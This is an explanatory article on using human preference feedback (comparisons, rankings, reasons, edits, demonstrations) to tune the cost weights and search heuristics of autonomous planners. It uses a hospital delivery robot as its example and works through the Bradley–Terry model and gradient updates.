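# Learning from human preference feedback to adjust the planning heuristics of autonomous agents

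## What a planning heuristic is and which parts of it feedback can change

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before taking them. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation and a goal, works out sequences of actions that would reach the goal, and picks one. Most real tasks allow many such sequences, which differ in ways that matter to the people nearby, such as speed, noise, risk, and how often somebody has to step aside. Designers can write some of these concerns down in advance. Others become clear only when people watch the agent work and find they prefer one run to another. Preference-feedback learning methods collect these judgements and use them to change how the agent plans next time.

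### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a nurses' station. It can drive straight through a busy ward or take a longer, nearly empty service corridor.

The state is everything the planner tracks: where the robot is, how much charge it has, whether the medicine is on board, and how crowded each stretch of floor is. An action changes the state, for instance by moving the robot from one waypoint to the next. The goal is a condition on the state, in this case that the medicine is at the station. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one where the goal holds. Each action has a cost, and the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions.

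An episode is one complete run, from pharmacy to station. Its trajectory is the record of the states the robot passed through and the actions it took. The trajectory can differ from the plan if, for example, the robot plans to go through a clear doorway but has to wait forty seconds behind a bed. The operator is the person who supervises the robot and judges its episodes, here perhaps the nurse in charge of the ward.

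Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, found that units in one hospital reacted very differently to an autonomous delivery robot. In the medical units, staff had little tolerance for interruptions, traffic and clutter in the robot's path caused breakdowns, and people resisted the robot. The post-partum units worked it into their routine. A single factory setting for how strongly the robot avoids crowds would probably have suited one group of units at the expense of the other.

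### Two senses of "heuristic"

In the narrow, technical sense, a heuristic is a search heuristic, a function h(s) that estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal from state s. A search algorithm uses these estimates to pick which states to examine next, so that it doesn't have to examine every state. In the wider sense, a planning heuristic is any adjustable rule, weight or score that a planner uses to decide which plans to consider and which to choose. A search heuristic is therefore one kind of planning heuristic.

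Both appear in the robot planner that Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026), in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, built for places full of people. Each step between neighbouring waypoints costs

1 × distance + 10 × expected crowd density + 5 × expected battery use.

The three weights determine which route ranks best. The planner's search heuristic is separate and equals the straight-line distance to the goal multiplied by the distance weight. To show what each part does, the following example leaves out the battery and uses made-up numbers for the hospital.

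| Route | Length in metres | Crowd density, summed over waypoints | Cost at crowd weight 10 | Cost at crowd weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the ward | 60 | 2.0 | 80 | 100 |
| Service corridor | 90 | 0.2 | 92 | 94 |

The robot drives through the ward at a crowd weight of 10 and takes the corridor at 20, with the switch at about 16.7. The building is the same in both columns, but the higher weight increases how much extra distance the robot will travel to avoid people.

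An engineer could instead change h, which is 50 at the start if the station lies 50 metres from the pharmacy in a straight line. Replacing h with zero everywhere makes the search examine more waypoints, because it no longer favours those near the goal, but the route it finds has the same cost. This holds for A*, a standard search algorithm, whenever h is admissible, which means that h(s) never exceeds the cost of the cheapest plan from s. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had a language model write heuristics along with computer-checked proofs that they were admissible. Their planner solved 281 test tasks from a 2023 planning competition, while Scorpion, the strongest planner of its type, solved 221. On every task that both solved, the plans cost the same.

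So feedback can change the objective (which plan counts as best) or the search (how quickly the planner finds that plan). This separation is less clear in other algorithms. Greedy best-first search always expands the state that h estimates is closest to the goal and ignores the cost of reaching that state, so a different h can produce a different plan, sometimes a worse one. *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (2016) starts from the observation that in this kind of search, the order in which h ranks the states matters more than its numerical accuracy.

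A weight can also appear in both the cost and the estimate h. Halving the distance weight gives the routes costs of 50 and 47, which ranks them exactly as doubling the crowd weight does. But if the engineer halves it in the cost and not in h, then h is still 50 at the pharmacy, which is too high because the lowest-cost route costs 47. A* then no longer guarantees the best route.

When an operator prefers a trajectory that the planner did not choose, scoring both trajectories under the current cost function, with the forecasts the planner had at the time, shows whether the search or the objective is at fault. If the preferred trajectory scores better, the search missed it and needs work. If it scores worse, the objective is wrong and more searching will not help.

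There seems to be little reason to ask an operator for feedback just to make search faster. A computer can count the states that a search expands without human input, and automated methods already do well on that measure. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026), language models rewrote search heuristics over hundreds of rounds, and the best result solved more unseen tasks under greedy search than the strongest hand-engineered heuristic. However, counting expanded states doesn't show which route people on a ward would prefer.

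### Five places where feedback can enter

- The weights in the cost or score: the crowd weight goes from 10 to 20 after the nurse has preferred several corridor runs.
- The search heuristic: h adds a surcharge to ward waypoints during the doctors' rounds, so the search examines the corridor first.
- The probabilities of different task breakdowns: "deliver the medicine" can break down into "cross the ward" or "take the lift, then the corridor", and the corridor version becomes the likelier choice.
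- Added constraints: the planner gets a new condition, such as staying out of the ward between eight and nine in the morning.
- The weights or written instructions of a language-model agent, whose plans a large language model writes: its instructions gain a line about using the corridor unless the delivery is urgent.

The closest real match to the hospital example works on cost weights. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019), in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, asked people to draw traffic rules for a transport robot on the map of an industrial facility: one-way roads, slow zones, areas to avoid. The robot at first treated every rule as binding. The users then chose repeatedly between two routes, one of which might break a rule to save time, and from these choices the system learned how much time saved would justify breaking each rule. Within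 20 choices performance improved by 14% on average, and nearly all users accepted some alternative to what they had drawn. (Performance here means task time, so the figure measures how much delay people's own rules had caused without their noticing. It is not a measure of satisfaction.)

In *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences*, Li, Cushing and colleagues (2010) assigned probabilities to the recipes a planner uses to break a task into smaller ones. They estimated these probabilities from plans that a user had carried out, without using comparisons. They also addressed the problem that people often cannot do what they would prefer. For example, if the lift to the service corridor is usually out of order, the log will contain many runs through the wards that nobody liked.

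The main choice about constraints is how strictly they bind. In *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance* (2024), the system turns each feedback statement into a formal condition and adds it to the planner's goal. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, separate hard constraints, which any acceptable plan must meet, from soft ones, which a person would like met but will give up if meeting them sacrifices too much else. They assume that designers already know the hard constraints, and learn only the soft ones from people's choices. That division looks sensible for a hospital, because keeping fire doors clear should not depend on anyone's preferences, and a hard constraint learned from a misread complaint could leave the robot with no route.

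In language-model agents, feedback can change the network itself or the text it works from. *MCTS-EP* (2025) changes the network by training a planning model on preferences between actions, although these preferences come from a search procedure, not from people. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes changing the text, with a user's edits to a draft plan updating the objectives and constraints for later planning. In these agents the objective and the search are barely separate, because the same network may both propose plans and choose among them, and one update can change how it does both.

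### The feedback loop

Whichever part the feedback changes, the order of events is much the same:

1. The planner plans a route under its current settings.
2. The robot acts, and logs the trajectory.
3. The system shows the operator two trajectories.
4. The operator judges them: one is better, they are equal, or they are not comparable.
5. A program learns from the judgements so far, usually by fitting a preference score, a function that gives preferred trajectories higher values.
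6. Engineers or the operator check the result.
7. The planner plans again with the new settings.

*Feedback-Guided Intention Scheduling for BDI Agents* (Dann, Thangarajah and Li, 2023) describes a loop of this kind for an agent that pursues several goals at once. An ordinary scheduler produces the first batch of trajectories. The user compares randomly drawn pairs, and the system fits a score to the answers and uses it to schedule a new batch. The loop stops when no questions remain or the user is satisfied.

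Their example is a household robot. In one run it finishes the dishes by 9:30 and the vacuuming by 10:30; in another, it finishes the vacuuming by 9:45 and the dishes by 10:15. Someone who wants everything done soon will prefer the second run, and someone who needs clean plates at 9:30 will prefer the first. The finishing times are the trajectory features, the numbers that summarise a trajectory for scoring. The choice of features limits what the loop can learn. If the hospital robot logs time and distance but not crowding, the score cannot represent crowding as the reason the nurse prefers the corridor, no matter how often the nurse chooses it.

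Checking is the step that varies most. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) held back about 37% of the comparisons from each of their score models and used them to guard against overfitting. Dann and colleagues trained on every answer to avoid burdening users with more questions, and let the user decide when the schedules were good enough. A hospital could also replay last month's deliveries under the new weights to see which routes change before the robot drives any of them.

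### Why judge after the episode

The operator could instead instruct the robot beforehand. Instructions take little effort to give, and planners have become better at filling in what they leave out. *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (Endo, Honda and Yonetani, 2026) starts from orders as vague as "carefully". A language model uses descriptions of camera images to identify regions worth detouring around and rank them. It ranks a resting person above a wet floor as something to avoid if the instruction mentions that the robot makes noise, and below it if the instruction mentions a full tray. One of the three simulated test settings is a hospital. But the tests treat the researchers' own rankings as the correct answers, and no one could have predicted from general common sense that two units of Mutlu and Forlizzi's hospital would react so differently to the same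 robot.

People are also poor at stating their own trade-offs. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (Suresh, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), participants chose paths through a grocery shop in a pandemic scenario. The paths they picked showed no correlation with how they assessed their own attitude to risk and urgency. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested showing users concrete plans for travel. Its agents had a fixed budget, which they could spend on asking a simulated user about preferences or on showing plans. Showing plans improved the match between the plans an agent would consider and those the user would accept by 9.7 points out of 100 with one language model and by 11.2 with another. The simulated user's verdicts agreed with the majority of 20 human participants in 11 of 12 scenarios, with a tie in the last.

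This evidence favours showing over asking. It does not settle whether a finished episode is better than a picture of a proposed one, because Zhang and colleagues showed plans that nobody had carried out, and Wilde and colleagues showed routes on a map. The argument for waiting rests on what execution adds. Castri and colleagues note that their planner's route is optimal only for the forecast costs, and the real ones may differ. Clutter, interruptions and an irritated ward do not appear on a floor plan. (Luck does appear in a finished episode, which brings problems of its own.)

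Correcting the robot during the episode can still save the delivery, which a later judgement cannot do. In *Incorporating Human Path Preferences in Robot Navigation with Minimal Interventions* (2023), a simulated robot infers the path a person prefers from inputs given along the way. But somebody has to be watching at the right moment, and a correction at one doorway reveals little about whether the whole trip was worth the disturbance. A comparison afterwards covers the whole trip and can wait until the shift is over. Narcomey and colleagues also cite research in which people found comparisons less demanding than corrections.

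The operator gives up precision. In an example from Narcomey and colleagues, a user prefers the run in which a kitchen robot closed the cupboards and also served the snacks before setting out the dishes. The choice doesn't show whether the user liked the closed cupboards, the order of serving, or both. Similarly, a nurse who prefers the corridor run may have minded the crowd or the squeaking wheels, and finding out which requires further comparisons.

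### From written preferences to learned ones

Planners could handle preferences long before they could learn them. In the mid-2000s, version 3.0 of the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for planning tasks, let a modeller state preferences, such as that a room should stay clean throughout a plan, and set a penalty for breaking each one. The modeller chose the size of each penalty, for example 5 or 7, and the planner minimised the total.

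Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, had a similar difficulty because somebody had to write the reward. From about 2011, several groups tried to learn the reward from people's ratings and rankings, mostly on small problems with hand-made features. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up in 2017. Their contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per answer. A neural network learned a reward from these answers while the agent trained on that reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can easily recognise but would struggle to demonstrate or define as a formula.

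The reward in that system trained a policy, a network that goes directly from observations to actions without a planner. Six years later, Dann and colleagues applied the method to planning. They kept the comparisons and the statistical model behind the score, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference. They used the score inside Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that rates possible next steps by simulating how they might continue. Their users compared whole schedules instead of two-second clips.

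## What kinds of feedback to collect after an episode

After watching a delivery robot finish its runs, an operator can pick the better of two runs, rank several, score a single run out of ten, give a reason for their judgment, write a comment, edit the plan, or drive the route to show what they wanted. These forms of feedback differ in how precisely they convey what the operator wants and in how much watching, thought and skill they require. Pairwise comparison is the usual choice, but most of the other forms provide information it leaves out.

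### Pairwise comparison

The operator compares two trajectories, and the learning program infers that the preferred one probably deserves the higher score. For example, a nurse who prefers the hospital robot's corridor run accepts 30 extra metres to avoid 1.8 units of crowd density. If the nurse's answer is free of error, the crowd weight must be at least about 16.7 (30 / 1.8), but we can't tell how much higher it is.

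Answering is quick. Participants in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) took 2.8 seconds per comparison on average. Watching is slow when the trajectories are whole episodes, because the operator sits through two deliveries to give one answer. The number of questions can also grow fast. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, covering every pair of 18 robot configurations took 153 comparisons. (A program that picks informative questions needs far fewer.)

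The main advantage of comparisons is that raters don't need a shared scale. One nurse's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, and the same nurse may score more harshly after a bad week. Both nurses can still say that the corridor run was better, and their answers can go into one dataset without conversion.

### What comparisons lose

Suppose three plans are worth 0.1, 0.2 and 10 to the nurse. Her comparisons show only that she prefers the third to the second and the second to the first. Another nurse, who values the same plans at 0.1, 9.9 and 10, gives the same answers.

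The difference matters when the planner faces a risk. Suppose the robot can either carry out the second plan for certain or try a lift that works half the time, leading to the third plan if it works and the first if it fails. Trying the lift is worth 5.05 on average to either nurse. The first nurse would want the robot to try it because she values the safe second plan at only 0.2, while the other nurse would not because she values that plan at 9.9. The planner can't learn which nurse it is working for by asking her to compare the three plans, since both nurses rank them in the same order.

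*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves a general version of this for language models. No training method that uses only comparisons between answers can always find the model its developer would like best. The proof uses two possible sets of preferences that agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more.

Statistical models can estimate the size of a preference from comparisons by assuming that people choose more consistently when the difference is larger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first nurse would prefer the 0.2 plan to the 0.1 plan about 52% of the time, and the 10 plan to the 0.2 plan over 99.99% of the time. But real datasets usually contain only one answer per pair. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that people can be nearly unanimous about trivial things, such as preferring an answer without a spelling mistake,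 as well as important ones, such as preferring correct medical advice to dangerous advice.

For a planner that scores plans on a few shared features, the loss is often smaller than the theorem suggests. If a nurse accepts a 30-metre detour to avoid the crowd but refuses a 60-metre one, the crowd weight lies between 16.7 and 33.3, so two comparisons give a range for how strong the preference is. This works only if, in some pair of runs, the trade-off between the two concerns is close enough that the answer is in doubt. When one run ends in a collision, everyone picks the other, so such comparisons can't be used to estimate how much avoiding collisions matters.

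### Rankings, ratings and amounts

Ranking produces more judgements per recording watched than pairwise comparison. An operator who ranks five runs supplies ten pairwise judgements after watching five recordings, while ten separate comparisons would require watching twenty. Users of the tool in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time than with a pairwise tool, and had a lower error rate. The resulting behaviour was also better in seven of ten sessions. However, long episodes are harder to remember, and one ranking mistake can reverse several pairs, as when placing the best of five runs last reverses four of the ten.

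With a numerical rating, the operator watches a single run and gives it a score, which the learner can in principle use as a measure of how good the run was. The simplest scale is good or bad. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes such binary ratings as fast and undemanding, but they require more questions. The weakness of ratings is that the operator's scale can shift. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) cites experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot relative to what they expected from it. A robot could therefore improve and keep getting the same scores, because the operator's expectations rise too.

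A compromise is to ask users which option they prefer and by how much. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) gave users a slider to show how strongly they preferred one trajectory over another, and two user studies suggested that the robot learned more effectively this way. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to get one chatbot answer instead of another, which labellers reported added roughly 6–10% to the time per item. They tested the method on 401 cases, each a choice between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons.

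Nobody actually paid, and it is unclear how well the result carries over from chatbot answers to robot runs. Still, the idea fits planners unusually well if people answer in time instead of money. An engineer can convert the answer to "How many minutes of delay would you accept to get the second run instead of the first?" almost directly into a cost weight.

### Comparisons with a stated reason

If people say which of two episodes they prefer but not why, the learned score can reward the wrong feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough for toys. Every pair of episodes compares a large red box with a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. A score that rewards redness fits these answers perfectly, but it favours a small red box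 over a large blue one.

Adding "because the box is larger" removes the ambiguity if the program uses it well. Hwang and colleagues convert the reason into a direction in the network's internal representation of trajectories. They split each trajectory's score into the part along that direction and the remainder, then train the first part to account for the preference and the remainder not to. In one simulated task, the larger cube was always red in training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. Their method ranked 82% of test pairs correctly. Training on comparisons alone reached 60%, and adding the reasons only as a second training objective reached 62%. When only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason, their method still reached 78%, so operators would not have to explain every answer. However, a program generated all these preferences and reasons, and human operators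 will sometimes give a reason that wasn't why they chose.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge 350 pairs of simulated off-road drives, with the same start, goal and obstacles within each pair. For each pair, the annotator picked one drive and ticked any reasons that applied, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. A small network learned to predict both the choice and the ticked reasons. The researchers then trained a driving policy on the ordinary task reward plus the learned score, and three annotators compared the resulting drives without knowing which version had produced them.

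They also tried a penalty that keeps the learned score small at each step and stops it from jumping between steps. The results below are for the larger of the two weights they gave the learned score.

| What trained the score | Drives that reached the goal without collision | Share of blind comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
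| Comparisons and penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Comparisons, reasons and penalty | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons helped a great deal when used without the penalty, but the penalty helped at least as much and requires no extra work from the operator. Adding reasons to the penalty brought no clear gain in the annotators' judgment, although the combination kept the largest distance from obstacles. At the smaller weight, the versions ranked differently on success, with the combination first at 78.3%, so the differences between the better versions probably don't mean much. The network here predicted reasons as a second output, similar to the version that barely helped in Hwang and colleagues' tests, which may partly explain the weak result.

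*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Twelve participants each tried preference questions with and without explanations, and after ten questions the explanations had clearly improved the learned reward. Explanations seem most worth collecting when there are few questions or when features tend to change together.

### Comparisons on named qualities

Annotators can compare two runs on separate qualities, such as speed, safety and tidiness, rather than choose which was better overall. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote the qualities themselves for one real-robot task, putting toast on a plate, while the researchers fixed the list in advance for three others. Annotators watched two full recordings side by side and, for each quality, chose a run or marked the two as equivalent. A single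 model learned to score a trajectory on any quality from its name, so what it learned about "fast" could also apply to "speed". The researchers then trained the robot's policy on those separate scores and conditioned it on high scores when they ran it.

With feedback on named qualities, the robot succeeded 75% of the time across the four real tasks, with 20 test runs per method on each task. The next best method, imitating demonstrations and successful runs, succeeded 37% of the time, and training on overall comparisons 33–34%. The toast task shows why overall comparisons did worse. In one run the robot might grab the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast. Annotators had no good way to say which run was better overall. On that task, named qualities gave 70% success, while overall comparisons gave 0%, or 10% when annotators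 supplied about as many labels as they did for named qualities. The advantage was much smaller in a simulated task of sorting objects into boxes, 84% against 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

Each label took a little over half as long as an overall comparison, because annotators could give several labels after one viewing. The annotators gave 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of toast runs, about five per pair. If the same saving applied to these runs, each pair took nearly three times as long as a single overall comparison would have. The extra time per pair is worthwhile when runs are long and watching them takes up most of the annotators' time.

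Separate judgements on named qualities don't tell a planner how to weigh those qualities against each other, which it must do to choose between a fast run and a hygienic one. Torne and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the policy each score separately. When they averaged the scores instead, success on the simulated sorting task was only 18%, but they also changed the training method, so the averaging may not be the cause. It probably makes sense to use named qualities to identify the features, and some overall comparisons to set their weights.

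### Comments, edited plans and demonstrations

A free-text comment can introduce a concern that nobody had thought to log. For example, an operator who watches one run might write "keep out of the ward during the doctors' rounds". In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık reports that learning from such language took almost half the time of learning from comparisons, partly because people watched one trajectory instead of two. Comments in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* ranged from 4 to 226 words.

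In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to turn each sentence of feedback into a map of extra costs, which the planner treated as either a lasting constraint or an intermediate goal. The planner had failed on 6.4% of tasks. One sentence of feedback fixed 81% of these failures, and a second raised the total to 93%. This feedback helped a robot that had got stuck, and it is easier to check whether a robot is still stuck than whether it behaved as someone would like. Text is also vague about amounts. A nurse who writes "too slow" hasn't said how much crowding they would accept for a faster delivery.

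The operator can edit the plan's steps, for example by replacing "cross the ward" with "take the lift, then the corridor". The learner can infer at least that the operator prefers the edited plan to the original, and the location of the edit shows which step was at fault. Assuming that the operator approved of every unchanged step is risky, since they may have fixed one thing and stopped. The edited plan is also untried, so it may be impossible to carry out or turn out worse than the original, for example if there is a queue for the lift.

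In a demonstration, the operator does the whole task. If it shows what they want, it should outscore every other trajectory they could have driven from the same start, so one demonstration usually narrows the possible scores more than one comparison. Demonstrations also take the most skill. Bıyık describes expert demonstrations as slow, costly and out of reach for everyday users. *Asking Smarter Questions* reports a lower overall workload for preference questions than existing data show for guiding a robot arm by hand, though the two figures come from separate studies. An unskilled demonstration can also teach the agent mistakes, such as when a nurse steering with a joystick accidentally clips a doorframe.

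### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon and colleagues proposed a single way to interpret all these forms, which they call reward-rational choice. Whatever the person does, the program treats it as picking one option c from a set C, where better options are more likely picks:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

r(c) is the score of the trajectory that option c represents, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is high, they nearly always choose the best option. To apply the formula, a designer must specify the set of options and a rule that maps each option to a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories.

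For a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on the screen, and with β set to 1 the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have driven. The framework also covers a stop button, where the options are to press it or not. Pressing stands for the run so far followed by standing still, and not pressing stands for the run the robot was about to complete. If the person presses the button, the program learns that standing still was better. Because every form of feedback yields a probability, a program can multiply the probabilities to learn from comparisons and edited plans together. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more informative later, for fine-tuning.

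A program can misread a person's choice if it is wrong about which options the person had. A nurse who steers the robot through the crowded ward because the corridor is locked doesn't show whether she minds crowds, but a program that wrongly counts the corridor among her options will conclude that she hardly minds them.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, tested such mistakes with simulated people in small grid worlds, where the robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. They sorted the mistakes into five classes by whether the program's assumed set was too small, too large or only partly overlapped the person's real one, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option. In the typical case the mistake did no harm. In the worst class, the sets only partly overlapped and the best option was unavailable to the person. When the person's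 choice was also the worst option in the program's assumed set, the program learned the opposite of the truth, for example that the person wanted more lava. The average loss in that class was about nine times that of the next worst, mostly because of a few extreme cases. They suggest assuming too large a set if in doubt, which makes this worst case less likely, although it would not have helped with the locked corridor.

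Comparisons largely avoid the problem because the program itself displayed the two options. This is perhaps as good a reason for their popularity as the lack of a rating scale.

### What makes a dataset suitable

Both runs in a pair should have the same start, goal and surroundings. Otherwise the nurse may prefer a run because it took place on a quiet Sunday, and the score will wrongly increase for its route. Some mixing could help, because *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons across different starts can narrow down the score further than demonstrations or corrections, which only relate trajectories from the same start. But the proof assumes that every answer is correct, and a nurse comparing a Sunday run with a Monday run has to discount the effect of the day herself, so matched pairs are the safer default.

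The logged features should cover what operators care about. The annotators in the toast task produced 41 different labels, which fell into six topics. Letting operators describe the first few dozen pairs in their own words is an easy way to find out what to log. The features also need to vary separately. If every corridor run happened at night, you can't tell from the data whether operators like corridors or night deliveries.

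**"Equal" and "cannot compare" as separate answers.** Bıyık reports that an "about equal" option made learning more efficient and the questions easier to answer. Only "equal" is evidence that two scores are close, while "cannot compare" often means that the recording left something out. Without these options, people in both cases have to choose more or less at random, and their choice looks like a real preference.

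Feedback is more useful when it covers varied plans, including good ones, because comparisons among poor runs only teach the agent to tell bad plans from worse ones. Feedback on new runs matters too, because annotators' standards change as the agent improves. When Torne and colleagues' robot was learning to fold shorts, annotators first judged whether each fold happened at all. Once the robot folded reliably, they judged wrinkles and alignment.

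**A useful feedback record includes who judged and what they saw.** In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it as a tiebreaker, and the instructions discouraged "equal" answers. Most labellers still preferred the lower-scoring clip when the higher-scoring one looked clumsy. In closer cases they may well have chosen based on the displayed rewards, and nobody could check this later without knowing that the rewards were shown.

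### Which planner part each form can update

| Form of feedback | Planner part it can best update | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Cost weights | Sets concerns against each other without a rating scale |
| Ranking | Cost weights | Gives more pairs for the same watching time |
| Numerical rating, slider or amount | Penalties for breaking soft constraints | Shows how much a violation matters |
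| Comparison with a reason | Cost weights of features that usually change together | Shows which feature decided the choice |
| Comparison on named qualities | The list of features and the score for each | Keeps speed, safety and tidiness apart |
| Free-text comment | Added constraints, or a language-model agent's instructions | Can express conditions and new concerns |
| Edited plan | Probabilities of different task breakdowns | Shows which step to replace and with what |
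| Demonstration | Starting values for cost weights; the search heuristic, if the planner missed a plan that its own cost function rates better | Supplies a complete plan to learn from |

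## Turning comparisons into a score, and choosing what to ask next

Pairwise comparisons are best suited to setting a planner's cost weights. To infer the weights from a person's answers, a program needs a formula for how likely a person with given weights is to give each answer. It can then look for the weights that make the actual answers most likely.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Let s(τ) be the preference score of a trajectory τ. The simplest score is a weighted sum of trajectory features:

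s(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + …

Each φ is a feature, such as minutes taken, and each w is its weight. Higher scores are better, so things the operator dislikes get negative weights. (A planner that minimises cost uses the same weights with the signs reversed.)

The model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 gives every option a positive strength v. Option A beats option B with probability v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)), so an option twice as strong as its rival wins two times in three. Scores can be negative but strengths cannot, so the model sets v = eˢ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^s(A) then gives

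P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88.

Fitting the weights requires a measure of how badly they predict the answers. For the i-th pair, let Pᵢ be the predicted probability that the operator prefers A. Let yᵢ be 1 if the operator did prefer A and 0 if they preferred B. The cross-entropy loss is

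L = − Σ [yᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)], with the sum running over all pairs.

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each answer, and it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. An answer that the model gave a probability of 0.98 adds 0.02 to the loss, while one it gave 0.02 adds 3.9. Minimising the loss maximises the probability of all the answers together. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, uses the same loss for scores computed by neural networks. A program can enter an "equal" answer as y = 0.5, which pulls the two scores together, but it should leave out "cannot compare" answers.

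Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly changing the weights a little in the direction that reduces it fastest. For a weighted sum and a single answer, each step is

new w = old w + η × (1 − P) × (φ(preferred) − φ(other)).

Here η is the step size and P is the probability the model assigned to the operator's actual choice. The weights therefore change most when P is low, and in proportion to the difference between the two trajectories.

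### One update by hand

Plan A takes 10 minutes and crosses the ward three times. Plan B takes 12 minutes with no crossings. The weights on time and crossings start at (−1, 0), so only time counts. The operator prefers B, and the step size is 0.1.

| | Weight on time | Weight on crossings | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | 0 | −10 | −12 | 0.12 |
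| After one step | −0.82 | −0.26 | −9.03 | −9.89 | 0.30 |
| After two steps | −0.68 | −0.47 | −8.26 | −8.20 | 0.51 |

At the start, the model gives A a probability of 0.88, so the surprise factor is 0.88. B takes two minutes longer and has three fewer crossings, a difference of (2, −3). The first step adds 0.1 × 0.88 × (2, −3), or about (0.18, −0.26). After the second step, B scores slightly higher than A.

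The weight on time has also shrunk, although nobody said that speed matters less. The operator may dislike crossings, or may not mind a two-minute delay, and one comparison isn't enough to tell which. The update splits the change between the two weights in the ratio 2 to 3 because those are the differences in the features, so the split depends on the units. If the log recorded time in seconds, the difference would be 120 instead of 2, and nearly all of the change would go to the time weight. Engineers therefore usually rescale features to similar ranges first.

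The answer suggests a trade-off. B outscores A when the penalty for a crossing exceeds two-thirds of a minute, and the final weights set that penalty at about 0.69 minutes.

Taking more steps on this one answer would make the score worse. The loss can always fall a little further, so the weights keep moving, and after roughly 70 steps the weight on time rises above zero and the score rewards slow deliveries. Limiting the overall size of the weights would stop their growth but would not prevent the change of sign. Asking a second question would prevent it, for example one comparing two runs without crossings that take 10 and 12 minutes. A designer can also rule out the wrong sign in advance. Katz, Maleki and colleagues did this in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* by defining their driving features so that more was always better and allowing no negative weights.

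### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 100 to every trajectory's score doesn't change the model's predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. This means you can't tell from a score of −8.2 whether plan B was good. The planner can use such scores to rank deliveries, but not to decide whether a delivery is worth making, unless somebody has compared a delivery with staying put.

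Programs that score individual steps often set the zero point by convention. *EnQuery* (2024), a method for robot navigation, rescales its learned step scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The choice of zero point is harmless when the compared clips have the same length, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) assumes, because adding a constant to every step changes both clips' totals by the same amount. But whole deliveries differ in length. If a planner adds up step scores over an entire delivery, and some ordinary steps score above zero, the planner can raise the total by prolonging the delivery with more of those steps.

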